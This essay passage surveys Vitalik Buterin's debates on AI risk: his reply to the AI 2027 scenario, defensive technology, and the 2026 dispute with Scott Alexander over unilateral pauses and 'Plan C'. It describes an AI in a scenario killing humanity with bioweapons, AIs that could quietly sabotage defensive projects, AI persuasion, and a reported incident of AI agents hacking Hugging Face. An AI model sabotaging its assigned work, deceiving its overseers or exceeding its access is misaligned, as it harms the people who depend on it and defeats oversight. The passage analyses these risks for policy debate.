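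Buterin answered that intelligence, unlike flight, is hard to specify. Success in the world often depends on politics, bluffing and reading other people, which humans evolved to do. He added that developers already build AI around humans, like a plane built around a bird, since they train it on enormous amounts of human text and video. This explains well why AI needed human material to get started, but it does not show that a finished AI would need a living human attached, because the training has already captured much of what people know.

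Buterin partly concedes the point about competition. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* imagines an economy of uploaded minds that copy themselves until nobody has slack for leisure, and Buterin fears that such an economy might even select against consciousness. He said that if he lived there, he might board a spacecraft and leave at 99 percent of the speed of light. Merging with AI would preserve human power only if someone stopped people from building stronger AIs with no human part. Buterin wrote in *My techno-optimism* that stopping every small group with laptops and GPUs would take a powerful world government, which is what he wants to avoid.

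### The dispute over AI 2027

By 2025 Buterin was more hopeful, arguing that people who fall behind in AI may still be able to defend themselves. He was replying to AI 2027, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published that April. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 fills the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then decides that the remaining humans are in the way. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

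Buterin objects to a scenario in which the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they were. Yet in the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and even aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings.

He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, instant warning of infection by three, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and says this would stop even measles. A 20-fold cut probably would. But a measles patient typically infects 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity, so after a tenfold cut each patient would still infect more than one person, and the disease would keep spreading.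 The estimate also assumes that nearly everyone has the equipment.

In Buterin's argument, even an imperfect defense could deter an AI from attacking. If an attack had a high chance of even partly failing, an AI that already held a comfortable position might decide not to risk it. This would work only if local authorities ran their own physical security and the attacker could neither hack the defenses nor talk people out of having them.

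Buterin thinks cybersecurity will strongly favor defenders in the long run, though many security experts consider it a lost cause for them. He expects developers to use AI to find the flaws in their code before they release it. He cites a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, but this is thin evidence because he took it from a survey by an AI research tool. His better argument is that if 100 million superintelligent copies cannot write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, they are less powerful than the scenario supposes. He admits that an attacker who alone had a superintelligent bug finder would find plenty of bugs at first. Defenders therefore need similar tools at about the same time.

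Buterin wants people to protect themselves from AI persuasion with an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have a slightly less superintelligent analyst on their side. A Taiwanese app already scans messages on a user's phone for dubious links and rumors. Even if not everyone has an AI analyst in time, protecting the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions might be enough.

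In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo (2025) replied that in the scenario's worse ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Abram Demski added under the same post that AIs would produce the defensive technology, and that in the scenario one coalition has all the best AIs. If air filters or secure software would hinder a takeover, the AIs could fail to produce them or produce bad ones.

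Demski doubts that more companies would solve this, because they would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. Correlated votes pose the same problem, and under the square-root rule that Weyl and Tang favor for voting blocs, a thousand AIs that always acted together would count as about 32. Buterin needs AIs that would refuse to join one another against humans, and the number of developers is a poor guide to whether they would. The coalitions that Millidge expects to restrain a leader could also form against people.

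Whether anyone would notice the sabotage is harder to settle. Tom Davidson suggested asking the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and having human experts draw up their own list. If the AI missed an excellent idea, its developers would have reason to be suspicious and could train it not to hold back. Kokotajlo thinks the AI could fund plenty of impressive defensive projects and neglect only those that would stop it. Some employees would suspect the truth but struggle to convince the others. Davidson's test seems worth running, but it depends on the experts knowing which ideas are good, which gets harder as the AI surpasses them.

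Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how close behind the leading AI its rivals must be to prevent a takeover. Kokotajlo fears that well-aligned AIs would lose to a hostile one six months ahead, and would feel better if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier. But he expects that making an AI safe would delay a company by more than three months. Davidson replied that a takeover would depend on physical equipment that takes years to roll out, so a six-month gap seems fine.

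Kokotajlo accepted part of Buterin's case. He agreed that it is a mistake to treat a single dominant AI as the only way forward, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the clean massacre in AI 2027. He wants international coordination on AI instead, and he challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, covering who would build the defenses and when. Writing it would be a useful test, because Buterin has shown that good defenses could exist in 2030, but not who would have both the ability and the motive to build them before the leader could interfere.

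### When armor is not enough

All of this depends on defense being possible. Under Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, technology may eventually make civilization so easy to devastate that only very strong surveillance and global governance could protect it. The "recipes for ruin" that Nielsen worries about would create such a world.

Buterin proposes to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". He argues that nobody can run universal surveillance in a world with no dominant power, and that each country's attempt would frighten the others. A powerful AI could also take over a central surveillance system and turn it against the people it was meant to protect.

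Kokotajlo agrees that armor is better where it works. But societies catch murderers because they can't put everyone in body armor, and he thinks armor won't be enough against superintelligence either. Buterin has shown that surveillance is dangerous, but that doesn't make armor sufficient. Buterin concedes that his biological defenses don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules). He expects people to find defenses against both, and doubts that an AI could use either to win as suddenly as it does with the plague in AI 2027.

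AI may also favor attackers and large organizations more than earlier technologies did. Defenders must protect every weak point because an attacker needs only one, and whoever owns the most computing power can run the most AIs. Buterin hopes new manufacturing methods will let communities make their own protective equipment without global supply chains. This would reduce the advantage of size, but local factories would not let a town run as many AIs as a large laboratory can.

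People reduced smog and acid rain and began to repair the ozone layer after the damage had been visible for years, but a superintelligence that went wrong might not leave anyone time to respond. The defenses would therefore have to be in place beforehand, and Buterin still wants superintelligence to come later. He thinks it would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in 30.

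## Should safety-minded companies reach superintelligence first?

Defenses take years to build, but several companies are already trying to build superintelligence. In autumn 2026, Buterin publicly disagreed with Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, about what the more careful companies and their staff should do.

Alexander started the exchange with "Against SURA", an essay on LessWrong. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", his name for a position he rejects. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, a company that takes alignment seriously must stop, even if it expects its rivals to carry on. Its worried employees should quit, even if they work on safety and think their employer is better than the others. A worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI on its own, even if it expects China to continue.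 Alexander objects that people who hold this view have no plan for what happens if the race goes on anyway.

### Plan A and Plan C

Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone, including governments, joins, which he calls Plan A. If that fails, he wants the most safety-minded companies to agree to pause together while they are still ahead. He calls any future without a global pause Plan C, and an agreement of this kind is his main hope for it.

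As Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, summarizes the reasoning, Plan A is the best plan and worth trying, but it probably won't happen, and many of the futures that go well depend on Plan C. People should therefore work for Plan A without ruining Plan C. Plan A benefits from public alarm, informed politicians and ways to verify a treaty, while Plan C benefits from leading companies that care about alignment.

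On this view, mass resignations would take the worried people out of the companies where they matter most. Reckless companies employ few worried people, so they would lose hardly anyone and would catch up. The pause in Plan C can last only as long as the careful companies' lead. If that lead were nine months and resignations shortened it by four, five months would be left for safety work.

The blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees with Alexander. Safety takes money and time, because a company has to monitor its models during training and delay when something looks risky. Decker thinks only companies with a lead and some market power can spare both. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he thinks a pause now would use up the lead too early. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he promises his views are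 independent.

Decker also argues that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment has worked. He uses this to argue against pausing, since a pause that lasted until we were certain would never end. But it is also a problem for Plan C, because the companies would not know when their safety work was finished, and their rivals' progress would determine when they released the AI.

### The case for leaving

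Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published an open letter on 8 October 2026 titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". Bengio (2026) addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He admitted that he had long told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find fixes in time, because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. People who work at a leading laboratory have a similar reason to believe that their laboratory is the careful one. They may be right, but this is a reason to want better evidence than their own opinion.

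In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026), who was about to join the evaluation group METR, argues that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety. He mentions an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic had not had an incident as severe, but he attributes this partly to luck. If he is right, the difference between careful and careless companies is smaller than Plan C requires. His move also shows that someone can leave a company and continue working on safety, although the company loses that person's help.

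Not all of Alexander's critics want companies to pause unconditionally. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) describes a conditional pause. A company would stop its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale research on making AI more capable, and move staff to alignment and products. It would define the pause itself, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. If other companies did not follow, it would resume training.

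This would reduce the company's lead without eliminating it, and would give rivals a real offer to respond to. Irving says that Alexander attacks a weaker version of the idea, and that Alexander admits this deep into his essay. Irving also doubts that a company would find it easier to promise to pause if others join. The company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals would do, and companies rarely do that.

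### Buterin's objection

Buterin replied on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He has counted Alexander among his top five heroes since he was a teenager, and says he has only medium confidence in his own argument. Buterin summarizes Plan C in four steps:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously race now, and widen their lead over those that don't.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies (possibly only one) pause together.
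3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the others catch up.

Buterin's objection comes from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s, from which he took the rule that people should treat one another in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. In "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons", Alexander distinguished asymmetric weapons, which work better for people who are right, from symmetric ones, which work equally well for anyone. He called logical debate asymmetric because, done properly, it can only prove true things. He called violence symmetric, along with emotional rhetoric, which worked for both Martin Luther King and Hitler. He argued that someone who relies on symmetric weapons can at best "win by coincidence".

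A lead in AI is a symmetric weapon in this sense, because chips and talented engineers work as well for a reckless company as for a careful one. It may even favor reckless companies, because they don't spend months on testing. Resignation has a similar flaw, because it appeals only to people with a conscience and so weakens careful companies more than the others. Public warnings are closer to the asymmetric weapons Alexander praised in his essay, since a false warning should be easier to refute than a true one, at least where people argue in good faith.

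Buterin also thinks both sides in many conflicts have good reason to believe they are right. He quotes a Chinese podcast about Bitcoin's block size war, a long dispute over how much data each block of its ledger should hold. The podcast's makers describe it as a collision between two ideals in which one must die for the other to survive. If most conflicts are like this, it is hard to tell a person who shows opponents no mercy for the sake of justice from a selfish one.

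### Three careful companies

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen under Plan C. Three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each sincerely believe that they are the most careful, and each follow the plan. They reach the point where they are supposed to pause. Each company makes the same estimates:

| What happens | Chance that the AI is safe |
|---|---|
| All three keep to the pause | 90% |
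| The company keeps racing and releases its own AI first | 60% |
| A rival breaks the pause and releases its AI first | 40% |

All three companies would rather pause than race. But if one pauses while a rival secretly continues, it ends up with the rival's AI, which it trusts least. Let p be the chance that both rivals keep to the pause. Pausing gives a 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) chance of safety, and racing gives 0.6, assuming that a company that keeps racing wins. Pausing is therefore better only if p is above 40 percent.

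If each company instead thinks its rivals' rushed AI would be safe only 20 percent of the time, p must be above 57 percent. Suppose each rival has an independent 70 percent chance of keeping its word. The chance that both do is 49 percent, which is enough in the first case but not in the second. Companies that are more convinced of their own superiority therefore need to trust their rivals more, but they probably trust them less, so the pause can collapse even though every company prefers it and none is selfish.

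According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin makes much the same argument. If several groups adopted Plan C, each might start treating the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat. The need to protect a lead would also encourage secrecy and an ever narrower view of who can be trusted.

The example doesn't show that Plan C must fail. A single careful company far ahead of the rest would have nobody to distrust, and inspectors could raise p by checking whether training had stopped. Governments would need similar inspections for a global pause, so work on verification helps both plans. Mowshowitz argues more broadly that most of the actions Alexander assigns to one plan also help the other, though less.

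Buterin blames a change in the Bay Area's AI scene, which he says has gone from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. EconoTimes reports that he contrasts today's arguments over which companies, countries or elites should control AI with older ideals, such as open-source software and internet protocols that anyone can use without permission. Claims about a scene's mood are hard to test. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander believes that rationalists (the community around LessWrong) and effective altruists, many of whom belong to the same scene, have reached a consensus in favor of SURA. Buterin and Alexander may be reacting to different people.

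### If bargaining fails

Alexander replied that he had said many times he prefers bargaining (quoted at length in Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, 2026). Alexander accepts that the safety-minded companies might fail to agree on a pause, but he does not think the next step would then be to press the better side to surrender on its own.

He offers four comparisons. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out and hand Republicans the election. He thinks war is evil, but wouldn't ask good people to desert Ukraine's army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but wouldn't want one country to do so alone while its enemies keep theirs. He hates Twitter but stays, because if all honest people left, bad people would dominate it.

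Buterin's four steps are mostly fair to Alexander. The last one closely follows Alexander's own wording, and Buterin grants that the plan makes sense from the companies' point of view. But the steps summarize only Alexander's fallback and don't mention that he prefers a global pause. Buterin is less fair when he says that Plan C is "basically the exact same thing" as an American entrepreneur's openly jingoistic call to win the race. Plan C includes a pause just before the end of the race, and someone who only wanted to win would have no reason to pause then.

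Alexander's version of SURA is also harsher than the one Buterin defends. Buterin describes SURA as advice to an employee who believes their own company is recklessly building something that could end the world. He says nothing in that definition about what a whole country should do.

Buterin's test is also hard to apply to Alexander's question, because it identifies the rule that would be best if everyone followed it, while Alexander is asking what to do when others refuse. Two of his comparisons pass the test anyway. If every country fought only when invaded, there would be no invasions, and if every nuclear power kept its weapons only to deter the others, the result would be tense but might be stable. But if everyone tried to reach superintelligence before less careful people did, the result would be a race. Alexander can answer that the race already exists, and this is the strongest part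 of his case.

Pace thinks Alexander's comparisons leave out the fact that the better side is also building the dangerous thing. In one of Pace's own comparisons, drug cartels are arming to overthrow Mexico's government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. In another, a country races to gain enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction before a worse country can. Pace also imagines a lethally addictive social network whose founders promise to make it safe once everyone has joined.

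These comparisons capture the danger better, since a Democratic victory doesn't risk killing everyone. But the first two concern a government strong enough to stop both sides, while Alexander proposed Plan C for a world where nobody can. Pace's last example avoids this problem. A company that worked on AI safety is now turning to building a doomsday device, because its people are more upstanding than the competition and slightly smarter about safety. Pace asks whether an employee should stay, or leave and condemn both companies. Alexander would have to say that it depends on how much safer the company's device would be, and on whether leaving would stop anyone from building one.

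### What Buterin would do instead

EconoTimes reports that Buterin treats SURA as one option for worried employees, alongside gentler ones such as moving to work that is purely for social benefit or leaving the field with dignity. For everyone else, he wants to spread defensive AI tools so widely that no organization has a decisive advantage, and to add cryptographic checks and international oversight.

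Buterin is also sympathetic to laboratories in China and elsewhere that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Critics accuse some of them of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that Silicon Valley giants and national security experts want action against Chinese companies that do this. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, said he would do nothing and that America could have its own distillation regime. Buterin finds it hard to take the label "distillation attackers" seriously.

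Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. It wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and a crackdown on chip smuggling and industrial-scale distillation. The blogger Xe Iaso argues in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (2026) that this would amount to a ban. Anthropic also warns that people could use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. That concern is hard to dismiss, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

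Buterin's approach and Plan C conflict over open-weight models. Plan C works best when the careful companies are far ahead, while Buterin wants everyone else to stay close behind. If open-weight laboratories closed the gap from nine months to three, he would see less danger of domination, and a supporter of Plan C would see six months of safety work lost. Laboratories that use distillation may also add less variety than one would expect from their number, since models trained on one leader's answers could pick up its flaws.

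Buterin is more concerned than Alexander about people outside the leading countries. He argues that the big laboratories' plans for sharing wealth focus on people in their own countries and give nobody elsewhere an enforceable claim. Even if a company carried out Plan C perfectly, most of humanity would still depend on its goodwill.

He separately proposes a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights between jurisdictions, so that no organization holds the complete set. This is nearly the opposite of publishing the weights. The proposal is probably part of his answer to another question in the essay, about how he would approach safety if he were more convinced that superintelligence was near and more opposed to open weights.

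A model needs all its weights to run, so if three countries each held a third, any of them could stop it. As with the soft pause, one country could hold out for concessions. The model would also run slowly. If every token had to cross three oceans at about a tenth of a second each, a conversation would get about three tokens a second, although the system could handle many conversations at once. Anyone who trained the model in one place could keep a full copy, so the countries would have to split the weights from the start of training, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody reassembled them.

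### Whether to build it at all

Mowshowitz objects to Plan C because he thinks people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, unless they have a very good reason to continue. This objection does not depend on pluralism, since it would apply equally to one trustworthy company with no rivals, three companies that distrust one another, or a model with its weights split among many countries.

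He agrees with Alexander that a global pause may well fail and that much of the hope then lies in Plan C, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. He is unsure how likely alignment is to succeed under Plan C. But he thinks that moderate forms of SURA would probably help even Plan C, and that resignations accompanied by public warnings obviously work.

Mowshowitz adds in *AI #197* (2026) that alignment would not settle what happens next. Many people, including Mowshowitz, don't want to hand the future over to AI, but he expects strong pressure to do so once a superintelligence exists and thinks the known alternatives would all look worse. He considers it "kind of insane" to keep trying to build a superintelligence when nobody has a good plan for even an aligned one. Plan C would face this problem once the careful companies release their aligned AI, which is where the plan ends.
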